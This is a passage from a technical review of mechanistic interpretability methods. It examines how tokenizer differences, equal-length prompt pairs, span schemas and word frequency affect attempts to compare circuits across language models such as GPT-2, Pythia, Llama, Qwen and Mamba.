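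Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, studied the same task by looking for components with consistent effects across paraphrases of a prompt, so they could search for a circuit without corrupted prompts. In GPT-2 small, they traced the comparison of years mainly to two attention heads, head 1 of layer 9 and head 7 of layer 10. Restoring only the part of the model's activity associated with these heads raised the logit difference by 0.32 for years and by 0.40 for a version of the task about prices. But it lowered the difference by 0.50 on the indirect object task, so the heads may not be as specialized as the paper suggests.

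Zhang and colleagues also ran their method on Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. In their main analysis, they identify number-comparison heads only for GPT-2 small. Finding differently numbered heads in Pythia would not by itself show a different mechanism, since head numbers are arbitrary and Pythia's tokenizer may encode a different set of years as single tokens. A fair test would start from the years that both tokenizers split into two two-digit tokens.

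### Asking for yes or no

Another solution is to ask for an answer that isn't a number. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, used prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the logits of " Yes" and " No". Both words are single tokens in all the models they tested, so scoring no longer depends on how a model tokenizes numbers. Their stated reason for the change was to find a circuit that computes whether a statement is true, rather than one that might copy patterns from the prompt, and not to avoid tokenization problems.

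They made the corrupted prompt by swapping the two numbers, which reverses the right answer and keeps the token count the same under every tokenizer. They tested six models from three families and kept only those with at least 98% accuracy. In the table, each head's score is its patching effect.

| Model | Accuracy | Strongest head | Second-strongest head | Signal visible before the strongest head? |
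|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.8% | 0.32 | 0.28 | No |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8% | 0.37 | 0.20 | No |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | 0.23 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 0.08 | 0.07 | Yes |

In the Qwen models, Bhardia and colleagues found one or two heads in the middle or later layers that seem to create the signal for "greater than". When they plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation, the prompts with the answer "Yes" were mixed with the others before those heads and clearly separated from them afterwards. In Gemma, the two kinds of prompt had already separated several layers before the strongest head, and in Llama, two layers before it. The researchers conclude that the computation in Llama and Gemma is spread over many components and that the Qwen circuit does not carry over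 to other model families.

The evidence is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. Bhardia and colleagues argue that no head stands out clearly in either model, but Llama's strongest head has more than twice the effect of its second-strongest, a wider gap than in any of the Qwen models. The evidence for Llama comes mostly from the plots, which show only two directions, so a signal could exist in Qwen's earlier layers without being visible.

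Differences in which items each model is tested on are unlikely to explain the difference between families. Accuracies are so high that even a strict accuracy filter would remove at most 2% of the items from any model. In this respect, the new format allows a much cleaner comparison than the benchmark's arithmetic task. The way models tokenize numbers doesn't explain the difference either, at least not alone, because Gemma splits numbers into digits as Qwen does, but its results resemble Llama's.

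The tokenizers still split the numbers differently. Patching had an effect at the start of each number, at positions 3 and 9 in Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma but at positions 3 and 7 in Llama. The first number therefore takes two tokens in Llama instead of four, and 1923 probably becomes 192 and 3. Bhardia and colleagues take the effect as a sign that all the models attend to the most significant digit, but that position holds one digit in Qwen and Gemma and probably three in Llama.

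This could change how each model compares the numbers. If the researchers drew their four-digit numbers evenly, the first digits alone decide the answer in about 89% of cases. A Qwen model could do very well by comparing the first digits and looking further only when they match. Llama has no token for the first digit alone, so it has to compare three-digit tokens such as 192 and 198, or extract the first digit from each. This might partly explain a difference in where the signal appears.

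The larger problem is that the new task differs from the one researchers studied in GPT-2. In the year task, the prompt contains one number and the model has to favor a range of others, so a mechanism that raises the scores of 33 to 99 is a natural solution. In the new task, the prompt contains both numbers and the model has to evaluate a statement about them, so a mechanism that raises the scores of large numbers would be useless at the final step. Attention heads that write a signal for "Yes" in Qwen are therefore not evidence against the neurons that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2, and one model could even contain both.

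GPT-2 small is also hard to add to the new comparison. On the benchmark's simplest multiple-choice questions, where the prompt contains the answer, Mueller and colleagues found that it ranked the right option above the other three only 30% of the time, when guessing would get 25%. It would probably fail the yes-or-no format too. The redesign would then bring back the models that the tokenizer excluded but lose GPT-2 small, the model whose mechanism researchers know best.

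For the year task, a partial compromise is to use only start years that end in 9. If a war began in 1739, later years in that century have a tens digit of 4 or more and earlier ones have 3 or less, so the first digit Qwen produces after "17" shows whether its answer is right. For GPT-2, a researcher could add up the probabilities of the endings from 40 to 99 and compare the total with that of the other endings. This keeps the original wording and works for both models, but it leaves at most nine start years per century, tests only the comparison of tens digits, and still doesn't suit Llama.

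## Prompt pairs that must have the same number of tokens

Swapping the two numbers in "Is 1923 > 1987?" reverses the right answer and keeps the token count the same under every tokenizer. Most tasks have no such swap, so researchers have to find replacement words with the right number of tokens, and a word that has the right number under one tokenizer may not under another.

### Pairs matched for GPT-2

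Zhang and Nanda faced this problem in 2023 when they compared ways of corrupting a prompt. Each of their 145 pairs contains two factual prompts with different answers but the same number of tokens under GPT-2's tokenizer. They took the prompts from CounterFact and a smaller collection, Known1000. Both prompts in a pair state ordinary facts, so each could serve once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one.

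The paper uses the same pairs for three models. The average probability of the right token was 41.1% for GPT-2 large, 49.0% for GPT-2 XL and 50.1% for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so no pairs had to be replaced for it. The main text describes the 49.0% figure as accuracy, but the appendix describes it as an average probability. If the appendix is right, an accuracy filter might remove far fewer than half of the pairs for GPT-2 XL, because a token can rank first with a probability well below 50%.

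The token counts would need to be checked again for a model with a different tokenizer. Zhang and Nanda illustrate their method with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The table shows how two invented tokenizers might split these prompts.

| Position | Tokenizer A, clean | Tokenizer A, corrupted | Tokenizer B, clean | Tokenizer B, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The | The | The | The |
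| 1 | E | Col | Eiffel | Col |
| 2 | iff | os | Tower | osse |
| 3 | el | se | is | um |
| 4 | Tower | um | in | is |
| 5 | is | is | | in |
| 6 | in | in | | |

Under tokenizer A, the subject ends at position 4 in both prompts, so a researcher can test its last token, where earlier work located factual recall, by copying the activation for "Tower" over the one for "um". Under tokenizer B, the subject ends at position 2 in the clean prompt and position 3 in the corrupted one, so copying between matching positions no longer pairs these tokens. Patching position 2 writes the activation for "Tower" over the one for "osse" and leaves "um" untouched, while patching position 3 writes the activation for "is" over the one for "um". The model predicts the city from the corrupted prompt's last token, at position 5, where the clean run has no activation to copy.

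Counting from the end of the prompt would line up "Tower" with "um" again. However, GPT-2 adds a position signal to every token, so an activation moved from position 2 to position 3 may carry information about the wrong position. This matters most for mechanisms that use position, such as the indirect object circuit.

### Why noise is a poor substitute

A researcher can avoid using a second prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors the model starts its computation with. The prompt keeps its length, so the equal-length requirement removes no test items. Zhang and Nanda still recommend replacing words, and suggest noise only when the tokens can't be aligned or no similar word exists.

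They are concerned that noise gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. In the indirect object task, the heads that copy the right name normally give it an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers replaced the repeated name with the other one, these heads kept the same pattern with the two names' roles reversed. With noise, the heads split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

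The choice between noise and word replacement also affects which layers look important. For facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, word replacement produced a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did.

Using noise only for the model whose tokenizer gives the paired prompts different numbers of tokens is risky, because two models with identical mechanisms could then show peaks of very different heights. No standard correction exists, since the direction of the difference depends on the task. If one model in a comparison needs noise, the researcher should use it for the others too.

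### Exclusion, matching and padding

Recent studies handle unequal lengths in other ways. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studies how models can still answer correctly when part of a prompt is damaged. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traces how Gemma-2 2B infers a task from a few examples in its prompt. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

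| Study | Rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and Beck | Patch only two of four kinds of corruption, and exclude pairs of unequal length | Two kinds of corruption, plus an unstated number of pairs |
| Bakalova and colleagues | Choose substitutes with the same number of tokens | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pad the shorter segments, then discard samples with an absolute logit difference above 5 | Unstated for this step; 59, 67 and 22 of 200 pairs remained before it |

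Garg and Beck damaged prompts by deleting words, inserting irrelevant sentences, replacing words with function words such as "the", or shuffling the letters inside words. They ruled out patching for deletions and insertions because these change the number of tokens. For replaced words and shuffled letters, they excluded any example whose original and damaged prompts had different numbers of tokens.

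They describe these corruptions inconsistently, writing in one passage that replacement changes the number of tokens and in another that it preserves it. The first is more plausible, because common function words are almost certainly single tokens, so replacing a word of several tokens with one of them shortens the prompt. Only pairs in which every replaced word was a single token then survive, so pairs with rare words are more likely to be removed.

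Misspelling probably has the opposite bias. Garg and Beck's examples include "hndas" for "hands" and "scnintoas" for "sanctions". A tokenizer that keeps the correct word whole will usually split the misspelled one, so pairs with common words are more likely to be excluded. Combining results for the two corruptions would mix sets of prompts that were selected differently.

Both rules are also more likely to keep short or lightly damaged prompts. If each altered word has a 90% chance of keeping its token count, and we ignore cases where several changes cancel out, a question with 8 altered words has a 43% chance of being kept, while a passage with 30 has a 4% chance. The reading task probably lost the most pairs, because the researchers damaged the whole passage as well as the question.

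Garg and Beck report the same general pattern across pretrained models from several developers. Patching the damaged positions has a larger effect than patching the undamaged ones in early layers and a smaller effect in later layers. The layer where this switches varies by task. The equal-length requirement will have excluded different pairs for each tokenizer, so part of any difference between models in where the switch occurs could come from the pairs tested.

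They also trained small models on number sequences and gave every integer from 0 to 13,000 its own token. Replacing one of these numbers with another never changes the number of tokens in a prompt, so no pairs have to be excluded. The general pattern also appears in these models, which makes it less likely that excluding pairs created it. Only researchers who train their own models can use this solution.

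A typical prompt in Bakalova and colleagues' study lists Moldova with Chisinau, Georgia with Tbilisi and Tanzania with Dodoma, then asks for Germany's capital. To corrupt the prompt, the researchers replaced each country and capital with a random English word that had the same number of tokens. For example, "Moldova" became "misreference" and "Chisinau" became "nothosaurus".

This method can keep every prompt if the supply of words is large enough, but it makes the type of substitute depend on the name's token length. Common words are mostly single tokens, so a name with several tokens tends to be replaced by a rare word. Names that the tokenizer splits may therefore receive a stranger corruption than names it keeps whole.

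Matching token counts is harder when the substitute must also belong to the same category. Bakalova and colleagues replaced capitals with other capitals to test whether the model uses the link between a country and its capital. In one of their sample prompts, Tbilisi becomes Zagreb, but Chisinau and Dodoma don't change, possibly because few capitals have the same number of tokens as these two, so a random draw can return the original. If so, a name with an unusual token count stays in the dataset but often goes uncorrupted.

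A researcher who adds a second model with a different tokenizer would have to choose the substitutes again. The two models could then have the same clean prompts but different corrupted ones. Because the measured patching effect depends on both kinds of prompt, the comparison might be unfair even with equal numbers of clean prompts. Choosing substitutes that match the original words' token counts under both tokenizers would solve this, and should be easy with random words but difficult with capitals.

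Zhang and colleagues asked paired questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They had OpenAI's o1 write 200 pairs and told it to make both questions in each pair the same number of tokens, but didn't name a tokenizer. They kept the 103 pairs whose answers were single tokens for all three models.

The models' own reasoning created a bigger mismatch, because a model rarely writes equally long reasoning about a pentagon and a hexagon. The researchers first dropped pairs with responses over 3,000 tokens. This left 59 pairs for R1-Llama-8B and 67 for R1-Qwen-7B, but only 22 for R1-Qwen-1.5B, which tended to write the longest reasoning. The first two models must share at least 23 pairs, but all three share at most 22 and possibly none. This step tends to remove questions that a model reasons about at length, which are probably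 the harder ones.

For the remaining pairs, they ended both the reasoning and the answer with standard wording and padded the start of the shorter segments with filler tokens. They patched only the standard ending of the reasoning and a few tokens of the answer, so the rest of the text didn't have to match word for word. In one example, patching the reasoning token that named the answer moved the output about halfway from one answer to the other.

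Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that filler tokens can change what the model predicts. To control for this, they discarded samples whose absolute logit difference exceeded 5 after padding. Read literally, this rule removes the prompts on which the model is most certain, since a difference of 5 makes one answer about 150 times as likely as the other. They may instead have meant samples where padding changed the logit difference by more than 5. That rule would make more sense as a control, and would disfavor pairs whose reasoning differs greatly in length, because they need the most filler.

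### Grouping tokens by their role

To patch between two prompts, a researcher needs to know which tokens play the same role in each. Equal position numbers are a convenient way to find them but aren't strictly required. Wang and colleagues matched tokens by role for the indirect object task, identifying the positions of the names and the end of the prompt separately in each template.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) present a general method that divides every prompt into an ordered series of spans, which are groups of neighboring tokens with the same role. In a prompt about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" would each fill the span "Subject", however many tokens each one has. The list of spans is called a schema.

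The method builds on edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection between two components matters. Patching millions of connections one by one would take too long, so the researchers use an approximation:

score of a connection ≈ (corrupted output of the first component − its clean output) · (sensitivity of the logit difference to the second component's input)

The first factor is how much the signal changes, and the second is how much the answer depends on the signal. Both are vectors, and their dot product is a single number.

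Earlier automatic methods often added up a connection's scores over all positions, so a connection that scored 100 at one position and −100 at another appeared irrelevant. A connection with a small effect at every position could also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues tested both problems on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Among the top 1% of connections, the ranking changed by about 17% when they combined positions differently, and by about 4% when they used the same method on different samples.

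Their method therefore scores each connection separately at each position, and also scores the connections through which attention heads move information between positions. To score a connection between positions, the researchers recalculate the head's output with one input taken from the corrupted run, then multiply the change in output by how sensitive the logit difference is to that output.

The next step combines the token scores into span scores:

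span score = average over prompts of (sum of the scores of all token connections between the two spans)

Suppose a one-token name has a connection to the end of the prompt with a score of 0.6. In another prompt, the name has three tokens, whose connections to the end score 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1. The span score is the sum of these scores, so it is 0.6 for both names. If both spans in a connection have several tokens, the sum covers every pair of tokens across the two spans, so a three-token span and a two-token span have six connections to add.

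The algorithm then builds the circuit backwards from the model's output at the last position. At each step, it adds the connection with the largest absolute score among those that lead to a component already in the circuit. Once the circuit reaches the chosen size, the algorithm removes any parts that have no path from the input.

To test a circuit on a prompt, the researchers map the spans back to that prompt's tokens and disable all connections outside the circuit. They measure faithfulness in two ways. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same top token.

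### How the schema is made

The researchers wrote some schemas by hand and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others. The model received three groups of five prompts, proposed a schema for each group and merged the three into one. If it could not successfully apply the merged schema to at least 80% of the 15 prompts, it started again.

In one version, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens that most affected the studied model's answer. The mask used a score for each token, based on its embedding and the answer's sensitivity to that embedding. Claude had to give a token its own span if the mask marked tokens in the same role in many prompts.

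Claude then applied the finished schema to each prompt in the dataset. A prompt passed an automatic check if every token belonged to exactly one span and the spans were in the right order. The researchers discarded the prompts that failed, and required at least 90% to pass.

### Smaller circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the year and indirect object tasks, and Llama-3-8B on the indirect object task and a gender bias test. A prompt in the bias test reads "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by the question of whom "she" refers to. The researchers kept only prompts on which Llama gave the stereotyped wrong answer, "nurse".

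In all four cases, circuits that distinguished positions reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer connections than circuits that did not. In the year task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections for similar faithfulness. The schemas that Claude wrote with the mask did about as well as those that people wrote.

Some of the reduction in circuit size comes from how size is defined. A circuit that ignores position has to include each of its connections at every position, even if the connection matters at only one. The result shows that many of those copies are unnecessary, but not that the older methods selected the wrong components.

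A small circuit can also behave differently from the full model. In the bias test, small circuits often gave the correct answer, even though the researchers had selected prompts that Llama got wrong. Larger circuits mostly gave the stereotyped answer. A comparison of two models could therefore depend on the circuit size the researcher chooses.

### What spans do not rescue

Spans let researchers combine prompts of different lengths. "Mary and John went to the store" and "Mary and John were commuting to the hospital" can contribute to one circuit, even though their final words are at different positions. Without spans, a researcher who wanted results by position would have to analyze each template separately or keep only prompts of one length.

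Even with spans, the two prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens. The score of each token connection compares a clean activation with a corrupted one at the same position, and the scores are summed over a span only afterwards. In the indirect object task, Haklay and colleagues replaced three names with three unrelated ones, and the prompts stayed aligned because all the names were single tokens. If "Kwame" had two tokens and replaced "John", the tokens after it would be at different positions in the two prompts, and summing over spans wouldn't correct that.

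A researcher could extend the method by patching whole spans, for example by copying the average activation of one span to every token of the other. But the average of "Kw" and "ame" may not resemble any activation the model normally produces. Zhang and Nanda raise the same objection to noise. Copying activations only between the last tokens of the two spans would avoid this problem, but it would work only if those tokens carry the information the task needs.

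We also learn little from the experiments about important words that are split into several tokens. The professions in the bias test were single tokens, like the names. The events in the year task all had the same number of tokens, so "Black Plague" illustrates the idea, which the task did not test. Most of the variation in length came from phrases such as "to the store", which probably matter less to the answer.

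Spans also can't help if tokenization prevents the model from doing the task. Haklay and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, with its three-digit tokens, scores 0% on the year task and produces blank space instead of two more digits. They left Llama out of this task because it would have given no correct answers to explain, however they divided the prompt into spans.

For the indirect object task, the researchers also filtered by accuracy, keeping for each model only the prompts it answered correctly. When the right answer came first in the sentence, GPT-2 small was correct on 92.5% of prompts and Llama-3-8B on 71.7%, so the two models' circuits came from different sets of prompts.

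### New choices

The first new choice is where to divide the prompt into spans. For the year task, the human schema and the one that Claude wrote with the mask split the start year into its first two and last two digits. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span. The prompts and the model were the same, so this boundary alone made the resulting circuits less faithful at small sizes and more faithful at large ones.

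Spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues had to separate indirect object prompts that mention Mary first from those that mention John first, and find a circuit for each group. Putting both names into one span would have kept the prompts in one group but mixed the signals that the task depends on.

Researchers must also choose how to combine scores within a span. If a three-token name has scores of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, the sum is 0.2, the average is 0.07 and the largest is 0.5. Haklay and colleagues use the sum, so scores can cancel within a span, as they found scores do across positions. Bakalova and colleagues also treat a word with several tokens as one position, but they sum the absolute values, which would give 1.0 here and tends to give higher scores to words with more tokens.

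The plain sum is probably the best choice for comparing tokenizers. Under the method's approximation, it estimates the effect of patching the whole word at once, which is meaningful whether the word has one token or three. Researchers should also report each token's score, because a sum near zero can mean either that no token has much effect or that two large effects cancel out.

Automatic labeling also removes prompts. In the runs with the highest pass rates, 92.4% to 100% of prompts passed the check, but other runs had much lower rates. For one set of indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small, three runs of the same procedure accepted 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8%. Prompts with unusual wording are probably the most likely to fail. Haklay and colleagues limited the effect of these differences by evaluating all the circuits for a task on the prompts that passed in every run, which left about 90%.

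Labels can pass the check and still be wrong. When a person applied Claude's schemas to the same prompts, 81.5% to 100% of the spans matched. The researchers kept the wrongly labeled prompts because they had no automatic way to find them. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o could not meet the thresholds. Today's models are much stronger and would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to choose among several reasonable schemas.

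The most important decision for a replication claim is whether to use the same schema for both models. Haklay and colleagues recommend fitting a schema to each combination of task and model, partly because Claude's schemas did slightly better than the human one for Llama on the indirect object task. But they report in their appendix that the difference between those schemas was not significant, so the evidence for this advice is weak. Using different schemas would also make the models harder to compare, since a connection from "first name" to "last word" has no counterpart in a circuit whose schema puts both names in one span.

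Defining the schema in words, before applying any tokenizer, would give both models the same roles. "Priya" could then be one token in one model and two in the other and still occupy the same span. Each model would need its own corrupted name with as many tokens as the original, or one name that meets this condition under both tokenizers. Repeating the analysis with one span boundary moved would show whether an apparent difference between the models depends on the schema.

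## Comparisons in which every model has the same tokenizer

If all the models share a tokenizer, researchers need to match names and prompt pairs only once. Many therefore use Pythia. According to *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), its models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data. Because they share a tokenizer, the single-token and equal-length requirements remove the same items at every size, so any effect of differing test items must have another cause.

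### What carried over from small to larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They also tested how well the 6.9B and 12B models did the tasks, but didn't look for circuits in them because that would have taken too much computing power.

| Task | What the model should prefer | Items | Correlation of circuit size with model size |
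|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The name that occurs once | 70 | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | "he" after a sentence about Paul | 70 | 0.60 |
| Year comparison | An end year later than the start year | 200 | 0.90 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" | 200 | 0.72 |

For each task, they estimated the importance of every connection between components and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They repeated this on versions of each model saved during training.

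They studied the indirect object circuit in more detail. Working backwards from the output of Pythia-160M, they found the same broad steps as in GPT-2 small. In the last step, some heads copy the remaining name and others lower the score of the repeated one. For each step, they calculated how much of the effect came from heads with the expected role:

share explained = effect of disabling the expected heads / effect of disabling all heads that could act at that step

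These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed and were also high in the larger models. The heads that copy names appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training at every model size.

The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which summarizes the circuit that Tigges and colleagues reported, lists four copying heads, all in layers 8 to 10. Only the function of the heads therefore replicated, and Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same.

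Some details differed between models. Unlike the larger models' circuits, Pythia-160M's has no duplicate-token heads, which look back from a repeated word to its first occurrence. Heads that suppress copying lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they lower the score of the wrong name, which helps with the task. Pythia-70M never learned the task, so it has no circuit to compare.

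*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) also claims that the share of heads doing specialized work stays constant across model sizes. It identified a role for 27 of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M (18.8%) and 65 of the 384 in Pythia-410M (16.9%). However, it examined only the 30 top-ranked heads in the smaller model and the 80 top-ranked in the larger, so neither share could have exceeded 21%. The point where the ranking scores level off is better evidence because it did not depend on a number chosen by hand. The scores leveled off after 16.0% of heads in one model and 18.2% in the other. The paper describes the result as holding across an eightfold range of sizes, but 410 million is only about 2.6 times 160 million.

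### Item lists written for GPT-2

Models that share a tokenizer all get the same items, but those items may still break the length requirements. Tigges and colleagues created their indirect object and year items with the generators from the original studies of GPT-2 small. Pythia has a different tokenizer, and in describing their data they don't mention checking that the names and years still split into tokens as the tasks require.

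The number of faulty items may be small or even zero. The two tokenizers share about three-quarters of their entries, and most common English first names are probably single tokens in both. But good task performance doesn't prove the items are sound, because if a name splits into two tokens, the logit difference for its first piece will usually still favor the right answer.

Patching would be more sensitive to the fault. The corrupted indirect object prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary". If one of the two names in an item had two tokens and the other had one, every later word would be at a different position in the two prompts. The year items have a similar weakness. Their corrupted prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to 01, which works only if the tokenizer separates those digits from the first two in both years.

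Any such faults would be the same at every size, so they probably don't explain the differences between Pythia-160M and the larger Pythia models. They matter more for comparisons with GPT-2, where the heads that suppress copying have the opposite effect. But a few misaligned prompts probably wouldn't reverse a head's effect, and Tigges and colleagues offer a better explanation. In Pythia, both names already have high scores before these heads act, and the heads then lower the score of the name that occurs more often.

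Venkatesh kept only sentences in which both names were single tokens. The paper reports sampling 500 sentences "per model", which doesn't make clear whether every model got the same 500. If they didn't, the items could still differ between models by chance, and the study used only 20 sentences to score each head. Using one sample for the whole family would avoid this.

### What a shared tokenizer leaves unsolved

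The accuracy filter can still remove different items for models of different sizes. This happened in Venkatesh's factual recall results, where most of the difference between three Pythia sizes disappeared once the comparison used only facts that all three models recalled. These models share a tokenizer, so the filter removed different items because the larger models recall more facts.

Tigges and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing tasks that small models can do. By the end of training, every model except Pythia-70M performed about equally well on each task. This makes the comparison cleaner but limits the conclusion. The researchers think that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, may show different trends.

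Pythia models all use the same tokenizer, so a single-token requirement removes the same facts for every model in the family. "Schwarzenegger", for example, is five tokens in all of them, so every fact with that answer is removed. Replicating a mechanism at five Pythia sizes therefore doesn't test whether it holds for split words, and adding a sixth Pythia model wouldn't change that. Adding GPT-2 would help with this name, which its tokenizer keeps whole. To isolate the effect of tokenization itself, researchers need to compare models that differ only in their tokenizer.

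### Pythia and Mamba

A shared tokenizer also helps when models have different architectures. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. Mamba reads text in order and carries information forward in a running memory called a state. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

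Since there were no heads to match, the researchers compared features. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as the phrase "more or less". For each feature in Pythia, they recorded its activity over a million tokens of text and looked for the Mamba feature that matched it best:

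similarity = highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer

The correlation compares the two features token by token, so both models must receive the same tokens. If the tokenizers had differed, the researchers would first have had to decide which tokens correspond.

| Pythia-160M compared with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random features | Below 0.196 in 99% of cases |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
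| Pythia-160M trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with a second set of autoencoders | 0.806 |

Changing the architecture lowered the similarity only slightly more than retraining the same architecture. In models with 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.792 for Mamba and 0.847 for a second Pythia model. Similarity was lower for RWKV, a third architecture, at 0.61.

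The shared tokenizer probably accounts for some of this similarity. The best-matched features were mostly ones that respond to a single token, such as a particular word, suffix or punctuation mark. Models with different vocabularies don't have all the same tokens to detect, so their features might match less well even if the models processed language in much the same way.

The researchers also compared how Pythia and Mamba continue a repeated pattern. After a sequence such as A B ... A, both tend to predict B. In Pythia and other transformers, one attention head records which token came before B, and a later head uses that record to find B. Mamba follows a similar algorithm, combining A and B and storing the result in its state.

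However, Mamba stores the pair one token late. Patching the input to the state in layer 17 at the position of B hardly changed the score for B, but patching it at the next position lowered the score by 9 to 17 logits on average, depending on the distance between the two A's. Someone who tested only the position of B would have concluded that this layer had no role in the task. Two models can keep the same information at different positions even when equal token counts line up the words in two prompts.

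### Frequent and rare words in the same model

Tokenizers mostly split rare words, so two models with different tokenizers may be left with test items of different average frequency. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of frequency alone in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They kept the task and tokenizer fixed and varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data.

The task was to copy a word from a meaningless sequence. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from Pythia's own vocabulary, so they did not need to recheck an item list from another tokenizer. They sorted the words into four frequency bands of 703 each, with matching word lengths. Within a band, the most common words were about 3.5 times as frequent as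 the rarest, so the four bands covered roughly a 150-fold range. A fifth, control condition mixed all four bands in proportion to the words' natural frequency.

They then searched for circuits in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The method starts with the whole model and cuts each connection whose removal barely changes the output. They ran the search in every model on three independent samples of words for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

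In the table, overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The accuracy columns give each circuit's average on its own condition and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
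| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands differed slightly more than circuits from the same band, and the gap was statistically reliable in every model. In all but the smallest model, rare words also produced larger circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the circuits kept 3.2% of connections for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common. But the circuits worked almost as well on other conditions as on their own, so these differences don't establish that rare and common words have separate mechanisms.

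In Pythia-1.4B, the connections found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. The circuits therefore differ mainly in connections that the model can replace with others.

Makou and colleagues summarize how well circuits transfer by dividing the accuracy gained on other conditions by the accuracy gained on a circuit's own condition. They report 81% to 97%, and say the gains come from adding connections found in only one condition to the common core. But the gains are as large as the difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, so the researchers probably added all of the circuit's other connections. If so, the percentages mostly repeat information in the last two columns of the table.

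Transfer was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute the difference to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. Even so, a circuit found with common words can be incomplete for rare ones.

### Would the method have noticed a real difference?

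A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method can detect a difference when there is one. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling MLP layers damaged only the memorized answers, so these models used different parts for the two rules.

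In these six models, the method found the difference. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is reassuring, although differences in real language models may be less clear-cut than one that the researchers deliberately trained.

They also copied the activation at the last position from one prompt into another. The four larger models then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The effect was strongest near the end of each network (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example). By then the model has probably finished choosing a word, so this test is better evidence of how the model represents the answer than of how it finds it.

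A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits transferred well across three frequency bands, and only Pythia-410M's circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points. Rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits, so that pattern may be specific to the copying task.

### What this means for comparing models

If two models' circuits were found on items of different frequency, a difference in their connections is weak evidence of a difference in mechanism. Within a single model, a better test is to run the circuit from each item set on the other set. A circuit can't be moved between models, so to compare two models, researchers can find a circuit in each model for each item set, then check whether the circuits differ more between models than between item sets.

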